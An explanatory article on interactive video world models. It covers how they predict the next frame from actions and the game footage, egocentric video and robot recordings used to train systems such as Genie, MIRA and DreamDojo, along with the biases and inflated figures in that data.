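# Learning Interactive World Models from Internet Video and Game Footage

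## What an interactive world model learns from video

An interactive world model is a neural network that takes past observations of an environment and an action, and predicts the next observation, usually a short piece of video. When a person presses a key or a robot moves its arm, the model generates what the camera would show next, and the cycle repeats. Researchers build these models to train software agents, to test robots and to use as a new kind of game engine.

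The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni et al., 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in the mid-twentieth century that people carry a mental model of the outside world and use it to foresee the results of different interventions. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) dates the modern line of work to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system that compressed images into short codes, predicted future codes and trained a controller inside those predictions.

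### Sampling the next state

Formally, the model approximates a probability distribution

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. It is a distribution because the same action in the same state can lead to several futures (an opponent may turn left or right), and the model draws one of them.

A camera never shows the whole state. For instance, it does not show what is behind a closed door. Practical systems therefore replace the state with a history. In Liu and colleagues' version, the model samples $o_{t+1} \sim p(o_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{H}_t, a_t, c_t)$, where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $\mathcal{H}_t$ contains the earlier observations, actions and conditions, and $c_t$ is any extra condition, such as a text prompt.

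An interactive world model samples from a distribution fitted to its training footage, instead of solving equations of motion as a physics engine does. Wang and colleagues blame this for the usual failures: objects that appear or vanish without cause, geometry that drifts, collisions that look wrong, and identical actions that have different consequences at different times. Of the 163 implementation papers in their survey, only 6 offered a way to query the state of an object or a physical parameter while the model runs. Whatever such a model gets right about the world comes from regularities in its footage, which is why the choice of footage matters so much.

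An ordinary video generator also samples from a learned distribution, but it takes its instructions once, at the start, and then produces a complete clip. Most such generators compute all the frames together, so early frames depend on late ones. This rules out interaction, because a key press at frame 11 cannot change frame 50 if the network has already generated it. An interactive model has to be causal, meaning that each frame depends only on what came before it. Jack Parker-Holder, who leads research on Google's Genie models, described Genie as "more of a language model than a classic video model" in heise online's May 2026 interview, *Like 2021 with LLMs*.

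Some systems are neither passive nor interactive because they follow a control sequence fixed in advance. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) separates these from passive models, which take no action input, and from interactive models, which accept new controls as the video unfolds.

### One prediction step

MIRA, a model of the car-football game Rocket League, is a good worked example because its developers published the whole procedure. The 5-billion-parameter model, described in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026), generates the views of four players at once, at 20 frames per second on a single Nvidia B200 chip.

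The step begins with compression, because a 720p colour frame holds about 2.8 million numbers, most of which describe texture that doesn't affect what happens next. An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress frames and restore them, turns the frames into much smaller arrays called latents. Hu and colleagues give three reasons to predict latents rather than pixels: the problem has fewer dimensions, the model doesn't have to invent unpredictable fine detail, and a well-structured latent keeps long sequences stable. They also found that an encoder built on DINOv3, an image network pretrained on other data, gave better and steadier predictions than one trained from scratch, although both reconstructed frames equally well.

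The network also receives the action as input, alongside the latents of the recent past. In MIRA, the action input is four streams of controller commands, one for each player. For a robot, it might be a series of joint positions. *GeniWorld* (2026), a model of robot manipulation, converts the robot's action into an image-like latent that lines up, position by position, with the latent of the scene.

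The network then generates the next latent, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into frames. MIRA adds the new latent to a fixed-length context window, drops the oldest one, and repeats the process. A sequence generated this way, with the model's own output fed back as input, is called a rollout.

Compressing video in time makes an interactive model less responsive. MIRA predicts ten latents per second, each covering two video frames. The base model in *OnlineWM* (2026) generates chunks of four latent frames, representing 16 frames of video. At 24 frames per second, a chunk of that size would last two thirds of a second, and a key press that arrives midway would have to wait for the next chunk. How much compression an interactive model can tolerate is still an open question. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) addresses it by judging each autoencoder on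 the world model that results from it.

### Flow matching

Some world models predict discrete tokens, as language models do. Many recent ones generate latents by removing noise, and train with an objective called flow matching. Let $z$ be the clean latent of the next moment, $\epsilon$ a sample of Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ a number between 0 and 1. The blend $z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)z + \sigma\epsilon$ is pure data at $\sigma = 0$ and pure noise at $\sigma = 1$, a convention that *HINT-WAM* (2026) applies to robot actions in the same form. The loss is

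$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(z_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - z)\big\rVert^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network and $c$ contains the history, the action and any text prompt.

During training, the network receives the true next latent with some noise mixed in and estimates the direction from the clean latent to the noise. The loss is the squared error of this estimate. The target $\epsilon - z$ is the rate at which the blend changes as $\sigma$ grows. To generate, the system starts from pure noise and takes small steps against the estimated direction until $\sigma$ reaches zero. Developers of real-time models train them to need only a few steps.

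A given noisy latent could have come from many clean ones, so the network minimizes this loss by outputting the average direction over all the candidates, which *iWAM* (2026) writes as a conditional expectation. An informative action shrinks the set of candidates. Without one, the model spreads its probability over every plausible future, and the starting noise alone determines which one appears. *StressDream* (2026) uses this property to control the video by choosing the initial noise.

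The loss also has no special term for following the action. It averages error over the whole latent, and a command often changes only a small part of the picture, so a network can cut most of its error by getting the background right. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues observed that MIRA produced plausible frames early and that most of the remaining training went to refining how actions map to consequences. Good-looking video is therefore weak evidence of action following, which means faithfully reflecting the given action.

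### Why rollouts drift

During ordinary training the history consists of real frames, but in use it consists of the model's own predictions, which contain small errors. Those errors make the next input slightly unlike anything in the training data, so the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors compound.

The usual remedies make training more like actual use. Diffusion forcing gives each frame its own level of noise, so the network trains on corrupted earlier frames. Self-forcing runs the model on its own samples during training. *GeniWorld* starts with real frames and later switches to the model's predictions. With diffusion forcing, MIRA's picture quality held steady for five minutes, the longest span its developers measured, and they saw some rollouts continue for hours without collapse. This is a strong result for a single game, but it is little evidence of how long a model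 would remain stable in an unfamiliar environment.

### Pretraining, post-training and the missing labels

Groups building a general-purpose model commonly start from a base video model, and few train from scratch. A base video model, such as Alibaba's Wan 2.2 or the base models in Nvidia's Cosmos family, is pretrained on large amounts of general footage and continues a video without any action input. Post-training on a smaller, targeted dataset then turns it into an interactive model. This stage restricts each frame to information from earlier frames, adds an input for actions, and usually cuts the number of denoising steps so that the model can keep up with a user.

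The hope is that the model learns how things look and move during pretraining, then learns what commands do during post-training. It might then apply the effect of "turn left", learned from a few games, to a street that appeared only in the pretraining footage. Whether this works, and how well, has to be tested.

Little footage combines a wide variety of scenes with a record of the actions taken in them. Web video covers an enormous range of places, objects and activities, but it almost never comes with action labels, which record what the agent did at each moment. A clip of someone lifting a kettle doesn't include the forces their hand applied, and an uploaded game recording doesn't include the player's key presses. Game and robot logs include actions but cover a much narrower range of scenes. MIRA's training set pairs 10,000 hours of video with the exact controller inputs of every player,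 but all of it comes from one game played by bots. Robot logs record joint movements precisely, but they cover few settings because somebody has to own and run the robot. Labelled logs can also contain a narrow range of behaviour, since competent players and operators seldom do anything strange.

Developers have responded by mixing data sources and filling in the missing actions. Liu and colleagues describe an early example, UniSim, which combined simulated environments, robot data, recordings of human activity and panoramic scans. Other developers infer latent actions, which are short codes for the change between two frames, and train on those.

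### Five kinds of generalisation

Claims that a world model "generalises" can mean quite different things, depending on what the training data lacked.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Scene | Footage of homes in training, a factory floor in the test |
| Object | A familiar kitchen, but a tool that appears in no training clip |
| Action, or combination of actions | Steering and jumping together, where the logs contain each only alone |
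| Body | Human hands in training, a two-fingered gripper in the test |
| Rules of behaviour | A game in which objects fall sideways, or a key that now locks doors instead of opening them |

Broad unlabelled video should help most with scenes and objects, since it shows many of both. It helps less with new actions, because the model still has to learn what each command does. A new body is harder still because the commands change form. A network that has only received key presses cannot use joint angles until further training teaches it what they do.

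New rules differ from the other cases because more footage of the ordinary world could make the model's predictions worse, by strengthening its expectation that objects fall down. The model's only evidence of a rule change is in the recent history. A high score on one row of the table is not evidence about another row, and a single test can easily mix several rows, as when a new robot also works in a new room.

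### Where public systems stand: Genie 3 and Genie 4

The best-known public systems are Google DeepMind's. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a model that turns a text prompt into a world users can move through in real time, at 720p and 24 frames per second. Scenes stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to about one minute, so trees beside a building kept their shape when they left the frame and returned. Google later opened the model to paying subscribers in the United States through *Project Genie*, an experimental prototype for building and exploring worlds.

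In the May 2026 interview, Parker-Holder said Genie still could not generate moving people or ambient sound. Five months later, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026, *Genie 4*) announced a successor that could generate both. It became available to eligible subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

The published durations for Genie 3 and Genie 4 conflict. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists "around a minute of continuous interaction", while the 2025 announcement listed a few minutes for Genie 3. The figures probably measure different things, such as how long a scene stays coherent and how long a session may run, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two models.

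Google acknowledges several limitations of Genie 4. Details and objects can shift over time, more noticeably in long sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. Modeling interactions among several independent agents remains an unsolved problem. The model also doesn't reproduce real places exactly, text is often legible only if it appears in the prompt, and the sound is not always accurate.

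The range of actions is also narrow. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed this as a limitation of Genie 3, where a text prompt could change the weather or add a character, but the agent in the scene did not necessarily cause the change. Users of Genie 4 steer with keyboard, mouse and text. In Google's robotics demonstration, a Gemini model writes a plan and passes its steps to Genie 4 as captions. Predicting the result of a captioned step is very different from predicting the effect of a particular joint movement. The demonstrations are impressive evidence about new scenes and objects, but much weaker evidence about new actions and new bodies.

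Google discloses very little about its training data. A Google DeepMind page states that Genie 4 builds on the Gemini family and that Gemini Omni, a video-generation model, anchors its simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour. Neither that page nor the Genie 3 announcement specifies what footage the developers used, how many hours there were, how much of it was gameplay, or how they obtained action labels. People outside the company therefore cannot check how much one of Google's examples, a landscape made entirely of stained glass, differs from anything in the training set.

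## Game footage as training data

Developers outside Google have described their training footage in more detail, and much of it is gameplay. Games have practical advantages over real-world filming. The computer running a game receives every key press, so software can log the exact inputs and their timing. The program also holds the complete state of its world in memory, including whatever is off screen. Large amounts of gameplay can be recorded quickly. For MIRA, the Rocket League model, Hu and colleagues recorded 12,454 hours of matches in about 26 days on 120 virtual machines.

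### Hidden state

A fight in *Black Myth: Wukong*, an action role-playing game, illustrates why the contents of a game's memory are worth recording. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Pixels to States* that when a player presses the attack key, the game first checks the character's stamina, the cooldown timers, and whether the boss is at a vulnerable point in its animation. It then determines whether the result is a miss, a hit or an interrupted move, and draws it. The same strike can kill a boss or only wound it, depending on its remaining health. A model that receives only frames and key presses has to infer such variables.

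Li and colleagues built a dataset of more than 90 hours of boss fights, recorded at 720p and 30 frames per second by crowdsourced players of differing skill. Their modified game logs the player's inputs at every clock tick, along with the positions of the camera, player and boss, the current animations, the active skills, and attributes such as health and stamina. A graphics add-on displays the colour image and a depth map in separate parts of the screen so that ordinary recording software captures both. Shared timestamps align the recording with the log. They also switched off the on-screen interface, which keeps the frames clean but removes the health bars, so a model trained on the frames alone has less information than a human player would.

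World models have so far made little use of recorded game state. In Li and colleagues' survey of the field, explicit game state has been used mainly as data and for evaluation. MIRA's developers, for example, logged the physics of the ball and cars 120 times a second but did not use the log in training. They used it to check whether predicted motion matched the real game.

Few developers have this kind of access to a game's internals. Most footage comes from public video, players who record their own inputs, bots, or saved matches that the game can re-render.

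### Public gameplay video

People have already uploaded an enormous amount of gameplay video. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used some of it to train the first Genie model. They searched for public videos whose titles had keywords related to 2D platformers, the side-on games in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. The title or description also had to contain a word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough", and they excluded titles with words such as "movie" or "unboxing". They cut the results into 16-second clips at 10 frames per second and a resolution of only 160 by 90 pixels. This gave them 55 million clips, or about 244,000 hours.

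Many of the clips were poor, with menus filling the screen or a streamer's face covering part of it. The team rated 10,000 clips from 1 to 5 in about ten hours, discarded the middle ratings, and trained a small image classifier, with 11 million parameters, to tell the 5s from the 1s. Filtering the whole collection with this classifier left 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours from hundreds of games.

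To test the filter, Bruce and colleagues trained a 580-million-parameter model on each version of the dataset. They compared the models by Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real clips, so lower is better. The model trained on the unfiltered set scored 61.4, while the one trained on the filtered set, with an eighth of the footage, scored 54.8, about 11% better.

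This comparison is good evidence that menus and faces are worth removing. It is weaker evidence for Bruce and colleagues' broader conclusion that quality outweighs quantity, because they compared the datasets at only one small model size and reported only FVD. A larger model might have been less affected by the unwanted footage, and FVD does not measure whether a character moves as commanded. FVD also depends on the reference clips, so if those came from the filtered set, the score favored the model trained on that set.

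The clips record neither the game's internal state nor the player's key presses, so Genie inferred eight latent actions from the video itself. The final model, with 10.7 billion parameters, could turn sketches, photographs and generated images into scenes with a controllable character, although Bruce and colleagues judged the results on these unfamiliar prompts only by eye. It ran at about one frame per second with a memory of 16 frames, both low by today's standards.

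### Recordings by players, with their inputs

Gamers use the platform Medal to capture and share short clips of their play, and its sister company, General Intuition, trains AI models on the data. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026), Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track for 3 billion uploaded clips a year. The clips come with action labels, which i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* describes as precise records of which button a player pressed and when. i-SCOOP puts the footage at hundreds of millions of hours. At one minute per clip, 3 billion clips would be 50 million hours, so reaching i-SCOOP's figure would take longer clips or several years of uploads.

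Pim de Witte, who founded Medal and runs General Intuition, argues that labels recording players' inputs matter more than the video, and that inferring actions from video alone is insufficient. He says the labels let a model separate the self from its environment. This is plausible, since when the view swings left, the player may have turned or an explosion may have thrown the character sideways, and the input log shows which happened. But de Witte's company profits from owning such labels, and testing his claim would require comparing models trained on logged actions with models trained on inferred ones.

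Accounts also differ on how detailed these labels are. Medal's examples, "player moved forward" and "goal was scored", are coarser than timed button presses, and a world model needs the timing. Coarse descriptions could still help with pooling data from different games, because "moved forward" means the same thing in two games that use different keys for it.

The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents* reports that the clips cover thousands of games, and contrasts their first-person view with the spectator's view on YouTube and Twitch. But a streamer's screen capture often shows exactly what the player saw, so the input log is a more important difference than the viewpoint.

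Medal's collection covers only a selection of what happens in games. Each clip is an "action-packed highlight", according to General Intuition's World Economic Forum profile. People save moments such as a winning goal, but seldom the uneventful play before them. A tool that records the screen and button presses would also ordinarily miss the game's internal variables. Li and colleagues' method captures far more information per hour, but a developer has to adapt it to each game.

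### Bot play

General Intuition trained MIRA on recorded Rocket League matches instead of Medal clips. It built the model with the French laboratory Kyutai and with Epic Games, which owns the game. In the recorded matches, a separate copy of Nexto, the most skilled public Rocket League bot, controlled each car. Nexto reads the game's internal state instead of the screen and issues commands 15 times a second.

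The team recorded each match on four machines, one for each car. A plug-in translated Nexto's commands into presses of nine keys and logged them with the video and the physics. If any machine had network lag or a recording fault, the team discarded the entire match. They aligned the four recordings on the end of the kickoff countdown, which reaches all the machines at the same instant. They then cut the footage into four-second chunks with one row of key presses per frame.

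MIRA's dataset contains 10,000 match-hours from 82,983 matches, spread evenly over three arenas. Each match has four views, which makes about 40,000 hours of video. The public release, Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, looks smaller. Its dataset card lists 15,769 training matches in 1.79 million four-second chunks, or about 2,000 match-hours. The release has a non-commercial licence.

Recording all four players lets the model connect each change in the scene to the car that caused it. A model that receives only one player's commands has to predict the other three cars without knowing what their drivers are doing. Hu and colleagues found that their single-player version often lost cars that had left the frame, and sometimes merged a car into the ball. The four-player model largely avoids losing cars, and they never saw it merge one into the ball. It also keeps the four views of a goal or a collision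 consistent. The developers hid some players' commands at random during training, so the model can drive any car without a human player.

Within Rocket League, MIRA handles some situations missing from its training data. Nexto, the bot in the recordings, performs about 390 actions a minute with little variation. Hu and colleagues found in about 5,000 hours of public Medal clips that people play more slowly and erratically, yet the model stayed responsive when people played it live. It also kept the scene steady when every car sat still, which never happens in the recordings. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has captured the game's dynamics.

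MIRA has learned some rules that hold outside the bots' habits, but in other places it has learned the habits themselves. When nobody touches the ball for a while, it tends to pick up speed and roll toward a goal, because a resting ball is rare in the training matches. In roughly forty minutes of human play, the developers also counted about 80 boosts and 30 jumps that no key press had triggered. The clearest cases came at kickoff, where the bots almost always boost toward the ball and the model reproduces the boost even if the human doesn't press the key.

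Hu and colleagues studied only Rocket League and left real environments to future work. Alakazam's *Model Card for MIRA Mini PSD*, which documents an independent 1-billion-parameter reproduction, lists "no transfer" among the limitations. The design can be used for another game if the model is retrained. *CS2 Latent World Model (MIRA-style)*, a small project whose world model has 12.5 million trainable parameters, applies the design to Counter-Strike 2. MIRA takes only key presses, so the project had to add mouse movements as an input.

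### Re-rendered match replays

Counter-Strike, a team shooter, can save a match as a demo file, a record of positions, view directions, inputs and events from which the game can replay the match. In *EgoCS-400K*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected public demo files of professional matches and rendered each round from the viewpoints of all ten players. This gave them clean first-person video of human play without recording anyone.

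The file's own clock keeps the video and the records aligned. In Counter-Strike 2 it ticks 64 times a second, and Guo and colleagues rendered the video at 32 frames per second, so each frame covers exactly two ticks. For every tick, a parser extracts the player's position, velocity, view angles, weapon and ammunition. It also decodes which buttons the player was holding. For the mouse, Guo and colleagues substitute the change in view angle between ticks:

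$$\Delta x_t = \psi_t - \psi_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta y_t = \theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$$

where $\psi$ is the horizontal angle, $\theta$ is the vertical angle, and the horizontal difference wraps around at 180 degrees. The same turn can come from a small hand movement with a sensitive mouse or a large one with a less sensitive mouse, so the original hand movement is lost. This matters little for predicting the next frame, since the picture depends on the angle. It matters more for training an agent that has to operate a mouse.

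The team discarded failed recordings, spectator views, and videos whose length did not match the demo file. They also split the videos into training segments with an algorithm that never cuts during a reload or a grenade throw, because a clip that ended halfway through a throw would show the action without its consequence.

EgoCS-400K contains over 400,000 videos and 10,000 hours of footage from more than 1,000 matches on 13 maps. That total counts each round up to ten times, once per player, so it represents roughly 1,000 hours of distinct match time. MIRA's 10,000 hours count each match only once, so its corpus covers about ten times as much match time.

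Guo and colleagues argue that skills learned from Counter-Strike, such as navigation, visual search and camera control, apply elsewhere. The game does resemble other settings in these ways, but only a test on other footage can show whether a world model can use that resemblance.

### Biases in game footage

Skilled play dominates most of these sources. EgoCS-400K consists of professional matches, and MIRA's footage comes from one very strong bot. Genie's search terms included "speedrun", a kind of video that experts make. Gamers post Medal clips to show their skill, according to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*. The *Black Myth: Wukong* recordings are an exception, because Li and colleagues deliberately recruited players of mixed ability.

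Footage of skilled play contains few failures, such as a car stuck against a wall or a player walking in circles. An untrained agent inside a world model will fail in these ways for much of its early training, which is when it most needs correct predictions. In MIRA, when a player did something the bots never do, such as sitting still inside the goal, one of the four views occasionally turned to noise before recovering.

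Hu and colleagues collected data that might stop the ball from rolling or prevent the uncommanded boosts. During the last five days of recording, each player had a 50% chance of becoming "noisy", meaning that its car received either no input or random input for stretches of the match. This produced 2,456 hours of matches with at least one noisy player. But they trained all the models in their paper only on matches without noisy players, so it is unknown whether the noisy data would help.

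Rare actions are a related weakness, which Hu and colleagues measured. They trained a classifier to detect, from 0.4 seconds of video, which of nine keys a player had pressed. They ran it on generated video and on real video that had passed through the same compression, then divided the first score by the second. A ratio of 1 means that commands are as easy to recognise in the generated video as in the real one. Common commands had ratios close to 1, while reversing and rolling in mid-air had lower ratios. Across the nine keys, the ratio rose with the command's frequency in the training data (correlation 0.82).

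Nine keys are a small sample, but Alakazam observed something similar in its reproduction. When it cut the number of sampling steps to make the model faster, air-rolls degraded before common commands did. The finding is worrying because even the least frequent of these commands, rolling right in the air, occurs in 18.7% of the 0.4-second windows. Many games have commands that a player uses once an hour, and a world model will probably handle those much worse.

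Game physics is stylised too. In Rocket League, where one unit of length equals one centimetre, the ball is 1.8 metres across, the cars can fly, and gravity is 650 units (6.5 metres) per second squared, about two thirds of the Earth's. A model trained only on this footage will learn that objects fall slowly, and more of the same footage would reinforce the error.

Each game also has its own controls. In Rocket League, the W key accelerates a car on the ground and tips its nose down in the air. In Counter-Strike, W walks the player forward, and the player looks around with a mouse, which MIRA does not take as input. A network that has learned what W does in one game has therefore learned little about what it does in another. To train one model on several games, researchers have to translate each game's controls into a shared set of actions or infer latent actions that mean the same thing in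 every game.

### One game in depth or many games

The corpora differ in breadth and in how much they record per hour.

| Corpus | Games | Amount of footage | Players | Inputs | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (2024) | Hundreds of 2D platformers | 30,000 hours after filtering | Uploaders | None | None |
| Medal | Thousands | About 3 billion clips a year | Medal's users | Button presses | Not described |
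| MIRA | Rocket League | 10,000 match-hours, four views each | One bot | Nine keys | Ball, cars, score and clock |
| EgoCS-400K | Two versions of Counter-Strike | 10,000 hours, ten views per round | Professionals | Keys, and view angle in place of the mouse | Player states and match events |
| *Black Myth: Wukong* dataset | One | 90 hours | Crowdsourced, mixed skill | Keyboard and mouse | Positions, animations, health, stamina and more |

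A large collection of footage from one game helps a model learn the consequences of commands, because it shows the same command in thousands of slightly different situations. The model can learn, for example, how a boost differs on the ground, in the air and just before a collision. Hu and colleagues found that additional Rocket League footage kept improving how well the model followed commands after picture quality had levelled off. But a model trained on a single game has no way to distinguish general facts from those specific to that game, since gravity and the position of the scoreboard, for instance, are equally constant in MIRA's data.

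A broad corpus can help a model separate an action from the artwork, because "jump" may lift a character in hundreds of games that look different. Genie's latent actions, for example, kept roughly the same meaning across varied starting images. But a broad corpus gives a model less practice with any particular set of rules, and its records are usually poorer. It can also leave gaps, since even hundreds of 2D platformers contain no examples of turning a camera in three dimensions.

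*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for breadth, though it describes an agent that plays games rather than a model that predicts them. The agent was trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, an average of about 75 hours per game. It takes in raw pixels and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It completed the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, a *Cyberpunk 2077* expansion absent from its training data, and made hours of progress in other games it had not been trained on, such as *Honkai: Star Rail*.

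An expansion shares its controls and much of its setting with the original game, so the results on unseen titles are stronger. Even those results are indirect evidence about world models, because a player in an unfamiliar game only has to choose a sensible key, and the game computes what happens next. A world model would have to predict that outcome, including the effects of rules it has never encountered. Zou has released the gameplay data along with the agent, so developers can train a world model on the same mixture of games.

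## First-person human video and robot recordings

In most games, a key press triggers a ready-made animation, so gameplay footage shows little about how hands grip, fold or unscrew real things. Developers who want a world model to predict such interactions use two other sources, egocentric video and robot recordings. Egocentric video, filmed with a camera worn by the person acting, is fairly cheap and covers many places, but its action labels are approximate or missing. Robot recordings have exact labels but cost more and cover fewer places.

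### What a head-mounted camera captures and hides

A camera on the forehead points roughly at the wearer's work, so it captures the hands, the objects they handle and the moment an object starts to move. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) used two vision-language models to check frames from 10,124 hours of footage of people at work. At least one hand appeared in 94.7% of the frames, and both hands in 76.3%. These rates are for edited footage, from which the team had already cut long stretches without hands. The rates also vary by activity. Both hands were visible in 86.3% of frames of sewing and 52.2% of frames of sweeping and vacuuming.

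The camera also captures the wearer's own motion, because every turn of the head shifts the whole picture. This motion can mask the smaller movements of the fingers. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a person's movement between two frames with 57 numbers covering the wrists, fingers and head. Wrist and head movements had values around 1, while finger movements could be as small as 0.00001. When a world model compressed all 57 numbers into a single code, it learned slowly and lost much of the finger motion. Rescaling the numbers was not enough to fix this.

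The lack of force data matters most in skilled handwork. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that a seamstress feels whether the cloth is aligned and adjusts her pressure as she sews. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), an employee of Objectways, an Indian company that sells training footage, explains that many Indian households eat from steel plates, which survive a grip that could shatter a ceramic plate. A world model has to infer force from indirect signs, such as how far a sponge flattens.

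A hand also hides the surfaces it touches from the camera. Memories.ai, a start-up that sells first-person video, makes a small camera worn on the head, chest or wrist. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that robot developers ask for the wrist view because a head camera can miss the exact moment a hand touches an object. Software that estimates hand positions from video is also less reliable when something blocks the view. The estimated labels are therefore likely to be worst during contact, when accurate labels matter most for training a world model.

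Better hardware helps with some of this. Meta's Project Aria glasses have two side cameras that follow the hands outside the main view. One company's headset uses two fisheye cameras, 6 centimetres apart, to estimate depth, but neither device measures force.

### Teleoperated robots

Most robot recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer logs the video and the robot's movements. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer et al., 2026) used a different method for each of its three robots. For one pair of arms, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and moved two hand controllers, and software calculated the joint angles needed to bring the grippers to matching positions. For another pair, the operator moved 3D-printed replica arms whose joints corresponded one to one with the robot's, and squeezed a trigger to set the gripper's width. The third robot, a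 humanoid, copied the wrist, fingertip and head movements of an operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset.

Every hour of teleoperation occupies a robot and a trained operator. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of the control rig, the staged scene and maintenance. Even ALOHA, a low-cost teleoperation station, costs about $20,000. Over a year, 50 people collected the 350 hours in the DROID dataset. AgiBot World's developers used 100 robots to record 2,976 hours.

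Teleoperation is also slow. Amirian and colleagues cite a study, EgoMimic, in which people completed 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 an hour through a robot.

Ma and colleagues compared about two hours of robot recordings with two hours of egocentric video, each drawn from a pool of 5,000 hours. The robots spent more time idle, stayed within a smaller space and performed a narrower set of actions on objects. The size of the difference is uncertain because the samples were small and the researchers had picked their egocentric pool for variety. Its direction is unsurprising, since a robot arm bolted to a table has limited reach.

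Like footage of skilled play, robot recordings mostly show success, because laboratories usually collect them to train controllers by imitation. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a robot world model from Nvidia, argues that this leaves too little variety for a model to learn what each action does, and that existing models often fail to respond to unusual commands as a result. If the gripper in every recording lifts the cup after closing near it, a model trained on those recordings may show the cup rising even when the gripper is commanded to close slightly to one side. MIRA makes a similar error in a game when it shows boosts at kickoff that were not commanded.

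Human footage can have the same bias. For the larger part of EgoVerse, Punamiya and colleagues told demonstrators to act decisively and avoid hesitation and corrective movements. This produces clean examples for a robot to imitate, but removes many of the slips and recoveries that a world model could learn from to predict what happens when an action goes slightly wrong.

### The main collections

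Gao and colleagues trained DreamDojo mostly on their own crowdsourced collection, DreamDojo-HV. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) uses another large corpus, from the company Mecka, to study how world models improve with more footage. The table compares these with other widely used collections. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Collection | Who acts | Hours | Scenes | Tasks | People recording | Record of the action |
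|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | Robot | 130 | 24 | 13 skills | – | Robot movements |
| DROID | Robot | 350 | 564 | 86 skills | 50 | Robot movements |
| AgiBot World | Robot | 2,976 | 106 | 217 tasks | – | Robot movements |
| EgoDex | Human | 829 | 5 | 194 tasks | – | Hand and finger poses, tracked by a headset |
| EgoVerse | Human | 1,362 | 240 | 1,965 tasks | 2,087 | Hand poses, estimated |
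| DreamDojo-HV | Human | 43,827 | 1.135 million, one per clip | 6,015 skills, estimated by a language model | – | Text |
| Mecka corpus | Human | 30,012 | 1,106 categories | 32,051 tasks | 14,019 | Hand, wrist and upper-body positions, and text |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | Human | 10,124 | 15,548 "environments" | 56 task types | 12,227 | Text and phone motion sensors |

The quality of the hand data varies widely. Gao and colleagues recorded 55 hours with motion-tracking gloves, but all in one laboratory. EgoDex covers five scenes and uses the Apple Vision Pro, which tracked the wearer's hands and fingers during filming. EgoVerse and the Mecka corpus give 3D positions for 21 points on each hand. EgoVerse estimates these positions from camera footage, and Mecka presumably does too, since its clips come from head-mounted cameras. These two collections cover far more places than the glove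 recordings or EgoDex.

DreamDojo-HV and HubEgo-100K have no hand poses. A typical HubEgo description, "Machine-sew and overlock sleeveless top seams", covers an entire episode, and the median episode lasts 4.9 minutes. It identifies the kind of work but not how the hands moved in a given frame. The descriptions are machine-written, and no human reviewers have audited them. HubEgo's motion sensors do record head movement, about 100 times a second.

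The totals in the table should not be added together, because the Mecka and EgoVerse collections may share footage. Mecka employees co-wrote the EgoVerse paper. A single industry partner supplied 1,035 of EgoVerse's 1,362 hours, while the academic laboratories supplied 75 hours on six tasks. EgoVerse has grown since the paper, and Amirian and colleagues found 4,003 hours listed on the project's website.

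Larger public collections can be less detailed. Egocentric-100K, for example, contains 100,405 hours of video from more than 14,000 factory workers, but its resolution is only 456 by 256 pixels.

### What counts as a scene

Gao and colleagues describe their training data as having about 2,000 times more scenes than the most diverse public robot datasets. The figure comes from dividing DreamDojo-HV's 1.135 million clips by DROID's 564 scenes, with each clip counted as a separate scene. The same paper gives a count of 9,869 unique scenes for the whole training mixture, which leads to a very different ratio:

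$$\frac{1{,}135{,}000}{564} \approx 2{,}012 \qquad\qquad \frac{9{,}869}{564} \approx 17.5$$

The advertised ratio compares the number of clips in DreamDojo-HV with the number of places in DROID. DROID contains 76,000 recordings, so counting clips in both datasets would make DreamDojo-HV about 15 times larger. Counting places in both also gives a ratio in the teens. That is still a big increase in variety, but it is less than a hundredth of the advertised ratio.

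The paper's claim of "96×" more skills has a similar problem. Its table lists 6,015 skills for DreamDojo-HV and 87 for AgiBot World, a ratio of 69, so the digits may have been swapped. Even 69 is doubtful, because a language model estimated the 6,015 from the text descriptions of the clips and may have split actions more finely than AgiBot's developers did.

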